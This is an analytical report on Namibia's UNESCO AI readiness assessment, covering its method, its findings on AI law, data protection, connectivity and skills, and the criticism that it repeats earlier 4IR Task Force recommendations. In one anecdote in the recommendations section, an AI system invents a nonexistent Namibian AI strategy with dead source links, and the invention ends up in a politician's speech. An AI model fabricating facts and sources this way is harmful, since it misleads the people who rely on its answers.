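# Namibia's UNESCO AI readiness assessment and its path to a national AI policy

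## What is UNESCO's readiness assessment, and how did Namibia carry it out?

Between 2023 and 2025, Namibia examined how well its laws, institutions, networks and schools equip it to use artificial intelligence (AI) and limit the harm it can do. It used the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a questionnaire with a suggested procedure that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, offers its member states. The National Commission on Research, Science and Technology (NCRST), a Namibian state body, carried out the assessment with UNESCO as part of a Japanese-funded pilot project. The report came out in the capital, Windhoek, on 11 August 2025. Namibia had no national AI strategy at that point, and the NCRST is using the report to draft one.

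### What the Recommendation expects of states

The RAM supports an earlier document, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (published in 2022), which the organization's 193 member states adopted on 23 November 2021. The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies. It then sets out ten principles, including privacy, human oversight and transparency, and eleven policy areas, including data policy, gender, labour and health.

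The policy areas mostly set out tasks for governments. Governments should set up a procedure for public authorities to assess the ethical impact of AI systems before harm occurs. They should protect personal data by law, with independent oversight and a right for people to see and erase what an AI system holds about them. A person or legal entity should always be responsible for what an AI system does, and no AI system should have legal personality. AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Recommendation also encourages states to write national AI strategies.

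None of this legally binds Namibia. UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, recommended that governments apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever legislation or other measures suit their constitutions. States also monitor themselves, and UNESCO supplies methods and advice. Shoki Kandjimi, a spokesperson for the Ministry of Information and Communication Technology (the ICT ministry), told the journalist van der Walt in October 2024 that Namibia had committed to the Recommendation but had no legal obligation to apply it (*Ministry focuses on responsible use of AI*).

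A government with no data protection authority, and few officials who understand AI, cannot do much with advice to audit algorithms. In paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, UNESCO accepts that states will start from different points in science, law, education, infrastructure and other areas. It calls readiness "a dynamic status" and undertakes to develop a method, the RAM, for interested states to find out where they stand at a given moment. The same paragraph provides for a companion tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, which assesses AI technologies themselves rather than a country's readiness.

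### Five dimensions

UNESCO launched the RAM in Prague in December 2022. UNESCO staff drafted the questions, and more than 20 outside experts revised them. The manual, UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), opens with five general questions, such as which ministries are responsible for AI and whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. The remaining questions are grouped into five dimensions. Some questions require a written answer with a link to the relevant law or policy, and others require a figure.

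The legal and regulatory dimension consists almost entirely of written answers. The team must state whether the country has an AI strategy, binding rules on AI, a data protection law, a framework for sharing data, rules for government purchases of AI systems and a freedom of information act, and whether people harmed by an AI system have any remedy. If the country has a data protection law, the team must answer eleven follow-up questions, such as whether people can have their data deleted and whether victims of a breach get compensation. If it has an AI strategy, there are ten, including whether the strategy has a budget, an implementation plan and provisions for monitoring. A country without a strategy has nothing to enter under those ten, but it can use them as a checklist for writing one.

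The social and cultural dimension covers gaps in internet use between women and men and between urban and rural areas, public trust in government websites, and policies on digital health and on the environmental impact of AI. It also covers whether there is enough online material to train AI systems in the official languages and in the indigenous ones, which matters a good deal in a multilingual country. The scientific and educational dimension covers research spending, publications, patents, degree programmes in AI, courses on AI ethics, and the share of schools with computers and internet access.

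The economic questions include the share of job advertisements that require AI skills, what companies spend on AI services and whether they buy these at home or abroad, and whether the state has a plan for workers whose jobs AI changes. The technical and infrastructural dimension covers basics such as electricity, mobile coverage and download speeds, as well as data centres (including the distance in kilometres to the nearest one) and the quality of national statistics.

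Some of these measures suit small economies poorly, such as the number of "Kaggle grandmasters" per head (the top rank on a data science competition website) and the number of papers per head at a single academic conference on fairness in computing. Many small countries will score at or near zero on these, which gives a ministry little to act on. UNESCO does let a team use local data where the international datasets do not cover the country, and skip questions as long as no category is left empty.

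According to the manual, the aim is "not to rank countries against each other". Each report describes a country's strengths and gaps, then sets out a roadmap, without giving an overall score. The reports are not entirely separate from rankings, because UNESCO wants them to allow comparison on particular topics and several of their figures are scores from other organisations' indexes. They still differ greatly from a true ranking, such as the AI Government Readiness Index by the consultancy Oxford Insights. The edition tabulated in the Media Institute of Southern Africa's *AI Report on Southern Africa* put Namibia 125th of 181 countries, behind South Africa at 77th and Botswana at 110th. A minister can learn from that ranking that the country lags, but needs something more like the RAM to learn which law is missing.

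### The procedure on paper

An annex to the manual gives an example of how to run an assessment, which UNESCO's field offices can adapt to the country and the budget. First, UNESCO secures high-level political backing, because the assessment will require information from ministries that have no particular reason to share it. At the same time, it forms a National Stakeholder Team. Ideally, this includes UNESCO staff, the ministry in charge of digital policy, other ministries, civil society, business, and academics from law, economics and computer science. A local consultant can coordinate the team and combine its members' work.

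A national launch event follows, with training in the method and agreement on a work plan. Much of the desk research takes little work because public datasets already supply many of the figures. The written answers and unpublished data are harder to gather. Participants at a midway workshop review what is missing, and the team may then return to senior officials to get it. At a concluding workshop, the team presents a draft to a wider group for comment. In Malawi, another country in the same pilot, the science commission NCST took part in such a meeting, which was called a validation workshop. The final step is to publish the report, with a roadmap of the institutions that the country needs to build or strengthen. A government can later ask UNESCO to repeat the assessment to measure progress.

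The annex does not require interviews, though they are a natural way to fill in a questionnaire like this, and it sets no minimum number of people to consult. Two assessments that follow the same manual can therefore draw on very different amounts of local evidence.

### From the Windhoek forum to the launch

Namibia's involvement goes back to the Southern Africa sub-Regional Forum on Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO and the Namibian government held in Windhoek from 7 to 9 September 2022. The then higher education ministry led on the Namibian side, and its minister, Itah Kandjii-Murangi, had signed the host agreement with UNESCO's country representative, according to Petrus, in *Namibia to host artificial intelligence forum*. The invitation covered the nine countries of UNESCO's southern African region. New Era's *Forum to interrogate ethical artificial intelligence* called the timing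 convenient for Namibia because a presidential task force on the Fourth Industrial Revolution was then studying the country's readiness for new technologies in general.

Ministers of science and of ICT attended, along with AI experts, business leaders and civil society. *Minister wants AI solutions for economic growth* (Siririka, 2022) reports that Kandjii-Murangi used the opening to question whether Namibia had the right technology for its problems in energy, health care, food supply and youth unemployment, and to call for a "reality check" on AI for development. According to MISA, participants also discussed both of UNESCO's tools, including the RAM, three months before the launch in Prague.

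The forum adopted the Windhoek Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Southern Africa in 2022, according to the secretariat of the Southern African Development Community (SADC, 2025). MISA lists seven countries that accepted it: Botswana, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The list does not include Eswatini and Lesotho, the other two countries in UNESCO's region. The signatories wanted a common southern African framework for putting the Recommendation into practice. *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a blog post from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, summarises what the Statement urges governments to do domestically. They should update their laws, above all on data protection, close gaps in connectivity, set up innovation hubs and strengthen science and technology teaching. The assessment covered largely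 the same topics three years later.

In 2023, UNESCO started a pilot of the RAM in six southern African countries: Botswana, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Denk reported for the national broadcaster that Kandjii-Murangi told UNESCO's General Conference in Paris that November about Namibia's participation and the pilot's support from the Japanese Funds-in-Trust. Japan places this money with UNESCO for agreed projects. Reports on the project do not say how much went to the pilot.

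The largest documented consultation took place at about this time. *Namibia will focus on ethical AI development under UNESCO's guidance*, by Terblanché, reports that more than 80 people from government, universities, business and civil society met in Windhoek to discuss how Namibia should apply the Recommendation. The article does not date the meeting, but a report by Ndhikwa covers what appears to be the same event, with the same senior official speaking on the same subject, and places the adoption of the Windhoek Statement "last year". The meeting was therefore in 2023, though the exact day is unknown.

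The official, Alfred van Kent, executive director of the higher education ministry, complained that many technologies come from abroad, from developers with limited knowledge of Namibian cultures and languages. Lameck Mbangula Amugongo, a lecturer at the Namibia University of Science and Technology, wanted coding to be compulsory. Speakers also raised privacy and the fear of job losses in a country where unemployment is already high. These opinions on what a national roadmap should contain may well have shaped the work, but a discussion among 80 people should not be counted as 80 responses to the RAM's questions.

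The assessment was under way on 22 April 2024 and still going in October. Kadhila (2024), in *UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment underway in Namibia*, called it a survey and said over 50 countries worldwide were taking part. At the end of that year, only Mozambique and South Africa had finished their reports, according to *A Year of Transformation*, the annual report of UNESCO's regional office. The report described Namibia as "at an advanced stage" and forecast completion by the end of March 2025.

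The NCRST's chief executive, Anicia Peters, presented the assessment at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Bangkok, held from 24 to 27 June 2025 (Kadhila, 2025, *National Commission on Research, Science and Technology presents AI readiness*). The Namibian launch followed about six weeks later, on 11 August, according to a photograph caption in NAMPA's *NCRST Readiness Assessment Report reveals lack of AI regulatory framework* (2025). Dino Ballotti, deputy minister in the new education ministry, delivered the speech of the minister, Sanet Steenkamp (Shalihaxwe, *AI readiness stalled by policy shortfall*). UNESCO's representative, Eunice Smith, also spoke, and Simeon Hamukoshi of the NCRST presented the results. The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation called the assessment the country's first structured evaluation of its kind.

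### Who did the work

Several public bodies in Namibia have a stake in AI policy. Their mandates overlap, according to CIPIT's summary of the assessment report. The table lists their usual duties and their roles in the assessment as described in published accounts.

| Body | Ordinary duties | Part in the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| NCRST | Coordinates, promotes and supervises research, science and technology; regulates biotechnology | Carried out the assessment with UNESCO |
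| AI Working Group of the NCRST | Brings together public, private and academic members to guide AI development | Contributed to the assessment |
| Education ministry (Ministry of Education, Innovation, Youth, Sports, Arts and Culture) | Education and innovation policy | Partner at the launch; the former higher education ministry led the project at the start |
| ICT ministry | Digital policy; oversees the communications regulator | Promised seats on a steering committee under the NCRST |
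| Communications Regulatory Authority of Namibia | Regulates communications | No account mentions one |
| Office of the Prime Minister | ICT and data policy within the public sector | No account mentions one |

The ICT ministry's role is less certain than it appears in the table. Kandjimi mentioned the steering committee while talking about a planned AI institute, so the committee may have had little to do with the assessment.

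Most of what is public about the Working Group comes from NCRST staff. Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen (2026), in *Building artificial intelligence readiness through coordination and collaboration*, write that it "contributed significantly" to the assessment but don't say what it did. The group has technical advisory committees, including ones on science and research, on data and computing centres, and on skills and training. These topics match parts of the RAM closely enough that the committees could have supplied answers to it, but it is unclear whether they did.

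Accounts differ on who was in charge. The broadcaster reported that UNESCO carried out the project in collaboration with the NCRST, while TechAfrica News' *Namibia Unveils Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) said the NCRST produced the report in collaboration with UNESCO. Gaiseb, in *Namibia assesses AI readiness*, named the education ministry as a third partner. This matters because UNESCO intended an independent consultant or research organisation to conduct each assessment, and the NCRST is hardly independent. It funds AI research, leads AI development in Namibia and is writing the strategy that follows from the findings. Peters and colleagues cite the assessment report for the view that the NCRST's own grants show a concrete commitment to the priority sectors. The arrangement makes practical sense, since a body that must act on a report has more reason to use one it helped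 to write. But the result is a self-assessment with outside help, so its praise of Namibian institutions deserves more caution than its list of gaps.

These accounts do not give the number of people the assessors consulted. The only headcount is from the 2023 meeting. The accounts also do not mention interviews, a count of returned questionnaires or a Namibian validation workshop, although there may have been all three. This makes little difference to findings based on statutes or school statistics, which readers can check elsewhere, but it matters more for judgements about public awareness or the competence of officials, which depend heavily on whom the team asked.

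## What did the assessment find on law, data protection, infrastructure and skills?

The assessors found no rules written for AI, no data protection law in force, too few specialists and large gaps in connectivity. They also found useful groundwork in teaching, research and public data. This section draws on published accounts of the assessment report, mainly press coverage of the launch, CIPIT's summary and the 2026 paper by Peters and colleagues. That paper is the fullest account, though Peters and colleagues work for the NCRST, one of the bodies behind the assessment.

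### AI rules and the laws around them

Namibia has no formal regulatory framework for AI and no clear structure for governing it, NAMPA reported from the launch. The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation highlighted a narrower gap, the lack of laws on AI procurement. This gap could cause problems soon, because the government is already digitising health services and its own purchasing. Many of the available systems come from foreign developers, and the purchase contract may be a ministry's best chance to demand test results, limits on the reuse of data or a way for citizens to appeal. Without common rules, each ministry has to work out these conditions itself.

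In her launch speech, Steenkamp said the lack of AI rules raised the risk of unchecked experimentation, algorithmic bias and harm to vulnerable people, according to Shalihaxwe. None of the accounts describes a Namibian case of such harm.

General laws still apply when someone uses AI. CIPIT lists four that support its ethical use, two of which, the Data Protection Bill and the Cybercrime Bill, were still drafts when the report came out. One of the other two, the Electronic Transactions Act, provides the legal basis for online commerce, electronic signatures and electronic evidence, and protects online consumers, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's country profile, *Namibia*. A shopper therefore has some protection when an online seller uses AI, but that description does not cover how an algorithm reaches a decision.

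The Access to Information Act of 2022, for which regulations followed in 2024, is meant to make government more transparent. It could help a journalist or a rejected applicant find out whether a ministry uses an AI system and what documents exist about it, but it does not set standards for the system.

According to CIPIT, the Cybercrime Bill would address crimes that wide use of AI is likely to make worse. The assessors also demand that AI law protect privacy and freedom of expression. Cybercrime laws often widen the state's powers to investigate what people do online, so how well the bill meets that demand will depend on its offences and the powers it would give the police. The accounts of the assessment do not list either. CIPIT also sees gaps in the existing Communications Act's coverage of AI.

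### The Data Protection Bill and automated decisions

Lidia Brito, then UNESCO's acting head of social and human sciences, wrote the report's foreword. Van der Walt's *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready* says Brito warned that Namibia plans to industrialise with AI and to digitise public services that rely on personal data, yet has no legislation to safeguard privacy. The state already holds a good deal of such data. *Not fit for purpose* (2022), a briefing for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a Namibian think tank, points to the biometric identity cards that Namibia introduced in 2005 and the biometric machines that checked voters in the 2014 elections.

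The 2023 version of the Data Protection Bill would cover both automated and manual processing of personal data, in companies and in government. *Securing Data Privacy* (Boda, Boesak and colleagues, 2024) summarises the Bill as requiring personal data to be handled transparently, fairly and lawfully, in most cases with consent. These rules would apply, for example, to a lender whose software rejects a loan application without human review. The lender could not normally use sensitive details such as race, political opinions or trade union membership unless the applicant agreed. A lender based abroad would have the same duties towards people in Namibia.

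The applicant could complain to a new Data Protection Supervisory Authority, which could investigate, apply for a warrant, arrange a settlement and publish its findings on the lender's practices. Breaches could lead to fines or prison. The previous draft, the Ministry of Information and Communication Technology's *Draft Data Protection Bill* (2022), also has sections on accessing and correcting personal data, which would help if the software had used a wrong income figure.

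CIPIT concludes that citizens would have recourse against profiling (the use of personal data to predict things like a person's health or reliability) and against discriminatory algorithms, but this may overstate their protection. A complaint is a good remedy when a lender has broken a data rule. It's much less clear what a loan applicant could do if the software used accurate data, with consent, and still treated people from one region worse than others. The most direct protection would be a right to refuse a decision made entirely by software, or to have a person review it.

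Section 11 of an early version of the law, the Government of Namibia's *Draft Data Protection Bill*, gave people the right not to be subject to automated decision-making, including profiling. The 2022 draft dropped the whole part on the rights of data subjects, the people whose data someone processes. It kept a definition of automated decisions that allows them only in accordance with section 11. This reference is apparently left over from the earlier version, because section 11 of the new draft covers the conduct and conflicts of interest of the Authority's board members.

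In its briefing, IPPR asked the ICT ministry to restore the missing part and said the reason for removing it was unclear. It also objected that the minister would appoint the board members, set their pay and have the power to remove them, whereas the 2020 draft had let Parliament decide on appointments. An Authority whose board depended on the minister in this way might be slow to act on a complaint against a ministry. The ministry held a workshop on the Bill on 22 and 23 August 2023. The journalist Frederico Links wrote afterwards, in IPPR's *Data Protection in the Age of Mass Surveillance*, that the workshop had left these concerns largely unaddressed.

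Boda and colleagues describe the Authority in the 2023 Bill as independent and its penalties as severe, so the ministry may have strengthened parts of the text. They mention no right concerning automated decisions, but their summary is short and the Bill may still contain one.

Until the Bill becomes law, the rejected applicant has no Authority to complain to, and the lender has no general duty to justify its use of the data. The constitution protects privacy, but the applicant would have to bring a case against the lender under that broad right. A later compliance report, which The Brief quotes, found that individuals have "no legal recourse to effective remedies". Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In* (2026) described the Bill as still at an early stage of the legislative process.

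### Overlapping mandates

According to CIPIT, the assessors found unclear mandates, overlapping responsibilities and weak coordination among the public bodies that deal with digital policy, and saw a risk that these bodies would duplicate each other's work. This could easily happen with data, because the ICT ministry, the Office of the Prime Minister and the NCRST all deal with some part of it. A hospital that wanted to share patient records with a developer might reasonably ask any of the three for guidance.

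New laws could add to the confusion. The Data Protection Bill would create the Supervisory Authority to protect personal data, while the law on access to information provides for an Information Commissioner to help people obtain documents, so the two offices will sometimes disagree about the same file. IPPR asked in 2022 for both laws to state how the offices would work together. The accounts of the assessment give no example of actual duplication and no estimate of its cost.

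### Schools, mobile signal and electricity

In 2023, 1,311 of Namibia's 2,004 schools (65.4%) had an internet connection, according to education statistics cited in the assessment. This figure may overstate pupils' access because it does not show how fast the connections are or whether pupils can use them.

Peters and colleagues cite this alongside two national figures, 92.7% for mobile 3G coverage and 64.4% for internet use. They took both from DataReportal, a website that compiles digital statistics, not from the assessment. Each figure measures something different, as does the household figure that Windhoek Express' *Namibian ICT developing faster than African average* reported from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

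| Measure | Value | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools online | 65.4% | Schools with an internet connection in 2023 | Assessment report, from education statistics |
| 3G coverage | 92.7% | People who live within reach of a 3G signal | DataReportal |
| Internet use | 64.4% | People who went online in the previous three months | DataReportal; the ITU gives the same figure |
| Household access | 78% | Households with access to the internet | ITU |

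Peters and colleagues' coverage figure may actually be the share of mobile connections capable of 3G or better, which leaves out people with no connection. Van der Walt's *Mobile connections decrease as population grows* cites DataReportal figures for early 2025 that put this share at 92.9%, very close to the coverage figure. Any error would be small, since the Digital Watch Observatory puts 3G coverage at 92% of the population in 2023.

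The figure for internet use describes 2023, although it appears more recent. The World Bank's *Internet users for Namibia*, a data series based on ITU figures, gives 64.4% for that year, up from 61.1% in 2022. The schools figure also describes 2023, which makes the comparison between the two fairer. DataReportal's count of users rose by about a fifth between early 2024 and early 2025, from 1.63 million to 1.97 million, but much of that rise probably came from newer data rather than new users.

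On these numbers, more than a quarter of Namibians live within reach of a 3G signal but do not go online. Some may be unable to afford a smartphone or mobile data, or may not know how to use them. The Brief, summarising an ITU report, says many people stay offline because of weak digital skills, cost and differences between regions. A household can also count as having access when only one person in it uses the internet.

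Namibia has about three inhabitants per square kilometre, so a network can reach nearly everyone by serving the towns and larger villages while leaving vast areas without a signal. Some of the uses of AI that the assessors favour, such as precision agriculture (using data to decide where and when to water, feed or treat crops or livestock), would take place in those areas.

Electricity is a separate problem. Peters and colleagues call rural supply a fundamental challenge but give no figure for it. A mobile mast with its own power source can serve a village whose houses and school have no electricity. People there may charge a phone at a shop or from a small solar panel and be counted as internet users. A school can't run a room full of computers that way, so better coverage by itself will not connect all 693 schools.

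Namibia's international internet links are stronger than its local connections and its capacity to store and process data at home. The country has two major submarine cables, WACS, which landed in 2011, and Equiano, which Telecom Namibia activated in 2024. CIPIT reports that, according to the assessors, the benefits of AI in health, education, farming and mining depend on wider broadband, data centres and services that work on mobile phones. TechAfrica News lists the setting up of high-performance computing centres among Namibia's strengths, but Peters and colleagues still list securing computing infrastructure as a next step.

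### Expertise, awareness and data

The shortage of expertise extends to the people who would write and enforce the rules. The assessors call for "addressing gaps in AI expertise among policymakers", in a passage quoted by van der Walt. These gaps make the lack of procurement rules worse, because officials with neither rules nor the training to question a supplier must largely rely on what the supplier tells them. The published accounts don't include how many specialists Namibia has, how many it needs or which ministries have the largest shortages.

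At the launch, deputy minister Ballotti said that public awareness of AI is low and that the media and civil society have limited capacity to engage with it critically, according to The Brief's *Policy and infrastructure gaps found in Namibia’s AI readiness* (2025). He saw this as a threat to democratic oversight. Low awareness also weakens any system that relies on complaints, since people cannot challenge an automated decision if they don't know software made it. The claim about awareness is plausible, but the accounts cite no survey to support it.

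Access is unequal by gender, income, location and disability. Broadband, digital skills and devices are scarcest in rural and low-income areas. The accounts give no breakdown by group, so it is hard to tell whether, for example, a poor woman in Windhoek has better or worse access than a man with a steady income in a remote village. This matters for policy because subsidised devices would help her more, while new masts would help him more. The assessors saw an opportunity to update the National Gender Policy to cover digital life.

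Namibia also lacks curated data for AI, meaning data selected, cleaned and labelled so that a system can learn from it. The assessors counted the national statistics agency's open data portal as progress. Researchers can use such a portal to study the population or the economy, but training a system to recognise a crop disease or transcribe a conversation takes other material, such as thousands of labelled photographs or recordings.

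The assessors saw an opportunity to include indigenous languages in local AI strategies. A health service that works only in English will be of limited use to patients who speak another language at home. Commercial developers have little reason to collect recordings for a small group of speakers, so someone in Namibia would probably have to organise and pay for that work. The accounts do not cover how much usable text or speech exists in any of these languages.

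### Degrees, grants and priority sectors

Teaching is one of the stronger areas. According to Peters and colleagues, the Namibia University of Science and Technology offers bachelor's and honours degrees in AI and a master's degree in data science with modules on AI techniques. The Bank of Namibia, the central bank, funded the university's AI and Robotics Accelerator, which supports the new degrees. TechAfrica News reports that the University of Namibia also has AI-focused programmes. On the day the report was launched, however, the broadcaster described the AI degree at the University of Science and Technology as still in preparation. Its graduates will take several years to ease the shortage.

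The research grants are harder to judge. Citing the assessment report, Peters and colleagues describe NCRST support for a food security and nutrition project led by Percy Chimwamurombe at the University of Science and Technology, and for work on climate-smart agriculture, space science and indigenous knowledge. They also mention a grant of more than one million Namibian dollars at the University of Namibia for processing and selling indigenous food products. None of these descriptions mentions AI, and food processing need not involve it, so the grants are weak evidence of a commitment to AI. A better example is the NCRST's funding, through a network of African research councils, for projects that use AI tools to detect disease early.

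Government plans, including the draft Sixth National Development Plan, already mention AI, and the assessors credited Namibia with work on cybersecurity and online public services. According to Gaiseb, Hamukoshi said at the launch that Namibia was almost ready for AI, but the RAM gives no overall score that could support this. Gaiseb also described private sector involvement as promising, while Steenkamp, in a speech quoted by Shalihaxwe, called both AI research and private sector involvement "nascent".

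The priority sectors are supposed to show where to begin. Van der Walt lists nine from the report: food security, water, energy, health, education, climate change, mining, security and logistics. The assessors also saw strong potential in broadcasting and tourism. Peters and colleagues name only four sectors, health, agriculture, water and energy, which fit the NCRST's research programme and are a more realistic number for a country with few specialists. CIPIT's list is also shorter than Van der Walt's, but it includes education and mining instead of water and energy. Health and farming appear in all three lists.

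## What did the report recommend, and are its critics right?

The assessors recommend that Namibia write a national AI strategy, pass AI-specific rules, set up a national institute and bring more people online. Most of these recommendations follow from the gaps they found. Three days after the launch, Lameck Mbangula Amugongo objected in *AI is more than a readiness assessment report* (2025) that many of the recommendations also appear in a report the government had received three years earlier.

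### The recommendations and the gaps behind them

The strategy would fill the most obvious gap, since no plan covers AI across government. Dwight Links reports in *Nam's AI Readiness Still Far* that the findings should guide the people who write it. A multi-stakeholder advisory council would address the weak coordination between public bodies, but if it can only advise, it can't settle whether the ICT ministry or the Office of the Prime Minister decides a question about data. It is also unclear how the council would differ from the NCRST's AI Working Group, which already has public, private and academic members.

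The assessors treat the existing ICT policies and the draft Data Protection Bill as legal groundwork, but add that "Namibia requires specific AI regulations", in a passage van der Walt quotes. CIPIT lists the topics as transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias, cybersecurity and protection online. If a lender's software rejected someone's loan application, a transparency rule could require the lender to disclose the software's role. An accountability rule could make a named person answer for the decision, and a rule on bias could require the lender to check whether applicants from one region do worse than others with the same income. The published accounts do not give this much detail, so the actual rules could be quite different.

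The Namibian Broadcasting Corporation and TechAfrica News list data protection law among the report's recommendations. CIPIT also includes a call for the Cybercrime Bill to become law, but doesn't make clear whether this came from the assessors or from CIPIT itself.

The assessors also want rigorous testing of AI systems in critical infrastructure. Software that runs a water pumping station or balances the power grid may use no personal data, so a data protection law would not cover it. Yet a fault could leave a whole town without water or power. Namibia has few people who could do the testing. The proposed "national responsible AI institute" might train or employ testers, but the accounts don't describe its duties or staff.

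For people who are offline, the assessors recommend wider broadband, cheaper internet access and more devices in underserved areas. Ethics teaching and public awareness would help people who already use AI, or are affected by it, but know little about it. Peters described one such case to van der Walt in *Can AI replace human intelligence?*. An AI system had invented a Namibian AI strategy, and someone wrote it into a politician's speech. The links the system had given as sources led nowhere, but nobody followed them until afterwards.

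Van der Walt presents an updated gender policy and the use of indigenous languages as opportunities, so the assessors may not have formally recommended either.

### What the minister added, and who has to act

Some of these items may come from the launch rather than the report. In the speech that Ballotti read out, Steenkamp called for a strategy, an advisory council, stronger data governance, investment in infrastructure and ethics in curricula, according to Shalihaxwe. The Brief attributes the same five items, in the same order, to the report, so its reporter may have taken the list from the speech. No other account attributes the council to the report. Gaiseb writes only that a council will follow the launch.

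Steenkamp also asked for public awareness campaigns, regional cooperation, support for AI start-ups and a place for AI in national development planning. The report calls raising awareness critical in a passage van der Walt quotes, but no account attributes the other three proposals to the assessors. Gaiseb reports that Ballotti acknowledged that government investment was lacking.

None of the accounts shows a responsible body, a deadline or a budget for any recommendation. The strategy comes closest, because the NCRST is drafting it. This is a serious weakness because, if nobody has tested the software on the power grid by 2028, a member of parliament will not know which minister to question, and each ministry can reasonably say that the job belonged to another.

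### Does the report repeat the work of 2022?

Amugongo, who spoke at the 2023 consultation in Windhoek and now advises on AI ethics from Europe, called the effort commendable but said it offered little that was new. He compared it with the work of a task force on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR), a label for AI, robotics, connected devices and related technologies. President Hage Geingob appointed the task force's eight unpaid members in July 2021. Its report, *4IR as an Enabler of Green and Inclusive Industrialisation* (2022), made 13 recommendations.

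| Topic | 4IR Task Force, 2022 | Assessment report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | One part of a wider 4IR strategy | A strategy for AI alone |
| Coordination | A 4IR Commission to coordinate and monitor the work | An advisory council |
| AI law | Consider an AI Bill, with no detail on its contents | Rules on transparency, accountability and bias |
| Pending bills | Fast-track the Data Protection and Cybercrime Bills | Pass a data protection law; possibly the Cybercrime Bill too |
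| Critical infrastructure | Make cybersecurity the top priority for funding, skills and law | Test AI systems rigorously |
| National AI Institute | Research, training, coordination and ethical development of AI | A "responsible AI" institute |
| Internet access | More masts, cheaper data, a review of duties on equipment | Wider broadband, cheaper access, more devices |
| Schools | Coding from Grade 0, devices, connections, retrained teachers | Ethics in education |
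| Public awareness | Digital literacy for everyone, starting with public servants | Greater awareness of AI |
| Gender policy | No recommendation | An update to cover digital life |

Amugongo is largely right. The assessors added little on the institute, internet access and the pending bills. Their main additions are the topics for an AI law, the testing of AI in critical infrastructure and the gender policy. One would expect these from a questionnaire about ethics, not from a task force concerned with industry and jobs.

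The overlap is unsurprising because Anicia Peters chaired the Task Force and then ran the NCRST while it carried out the assessment. Almost a year before the launch, she told The Brief (2024) that the Working Group was already planning a strategy and a national AI institute. So neither idea came from the assessment, and its support for them is not independent.

In some ways the older report is more useful. The Task Force proposed an owner for every recommendation, such as the Office of the President for the 4IR Commission, although it gave the AI institute four owners and its summary list has no deadlines or costs. It also documented its evidence better, reporting that it consulted more than 160 organisations and 660 individuals and received 514 responses to an online survey. Under its fairly specific design, the AI institute would report to the Office of the Prime Minister, borrow some of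 its staff from universities, companies and ministries, and eventually pay for itself. The institute would also promote AI while making sure that AI was ethical, and these two jobs can conflict when an institute needs income from the systems it develops.

Much of the repetition arose because the government had not acted on earlier recommendations. Geingob told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2022 that Namibia was developing a consolidated 4IR strategy (The Brief, 2022). In March 2025, the executive director of the Office of the Prime Minister, I-Ben Nashandi, was still calling for urgent action on the Task Force's proposals (The Brief, *OPM urges implementation of 4IR Task Force recommendations*, 2025). The Task Force had recorded a common fear among the people it consulted that nobody would carry out its proposals. If a country still has no data protection law after three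 years, an assessor has to recommend one again. But the delay also supports Amugongo's broader point that a shortage of reports was not holding Namibia back.

### Would the money do more in schools?

Amugongo would rather spend the money on people. He writes that the "millions spent on such reports" could pay for AI training in all 121 constituencies, and imagines giving electricity and fully equipped computer labs to 14 rural schools a year. That makes 70 schools in five years, which is fewer than one per constituency and about a tenth of the 693 schools that had no internet connection in 2023. At that rate, reaching all 693 would take almost 50 years. The comparison is rough, because some offline schools have electricity and some connected schools have no proper lab.

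The share could be even smaller. The Task Force put the number of unconnected schools at 1,300 in 2022, which would make Amugongo's 70 schools about 5% of the total. Unless some 600 schools came online within about a year, one of the two counts is wrong.

He gives no source for the millions and no cost per school. Japan funded the pilot through UNESCO, so cancelling the assessment would not necessarily have freed any money for Namibian schools. If he means Namibian dollars, each million comes to about N$14,300 for each of the 70 schools. That might buy a computer or two, but not a lab with a power supply. School labs may well deserve the money more than another study does, but they need far more than cancelling a study could free up.

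His criticism of the universities is harder to answer. He says that Namibia contributes almost nothing to AI research and that a bachelor's degree in AI means little if the lecturers lack practical expertise. He cites no figures, but the Task Force also found Namibia lagging in AI and related research. It counted 3,774 publications on AI and robotics for South Africa and 231 for Ghana, and gave no number for Namibia. Respondents to its survey rated the supply of scientists and engineers lower in Namibia than in any other African country compared. Peters and colleagues expect the new degrees to ease the shortage, but it is still unclear who will teach them.

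The NCRST is working on schools as well as assessments. Peters and colleagues write that it is running UNESCO-funded projects to bring coding and AI into the school curriculum, and that the Sixth National Development Plan includes AI training for teachers and pupils. Peters has also suggested training unemployed young people to collect and clean Namibian data, which would create some work and help with the lack of curated data. She said this would take significant investment.

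### Does it confuse AI policy with data protection?

Amugongo's third complaint is that the assessors confuse AI policy with ICT policies such as data protection. He says the United States leads the world in AI without a federal data protection law, and that Europe is reconsidering parts of its law for fear of holding back innovation. The edited version in The Namibian, *Why Namibia's AI future won't be found in a report*, uses the more careful phrase "no unified federal data protection law". The United States does have federal privacy rules for particular fields, such as health records, and many states have their own laws.

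The American example shows that companies can build powerful AI without a general data protection law. But it shows little about what happens to the people whose data they use, and Namibia mostly buys its systems from abroad rather than building them. The main reason to keep AI and data protection together, as CIPIT points out, is that AI systems need to process data on a large scale. CIPIT is particularly concerned about health care, education and public services. A hospital that gives patient records to a developer needs to know whether the developer may keep them, and that is a data protection question even if the developer only wants the records to train an AI system.

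Data protection and AI regulation still differ. A system that predicts when a mine's machinery will fail raises no privacy issue, and a lender's software can follow data rules and still be unfair. The assessors seem to accept this, since they asked for AI regulations in addition to the Data Protection Bill. That is close to the separate framework Amugongo wants. His objection is stronger as a warning about staff, because a lawyer who knows data protection may not know how to test a model for bias.

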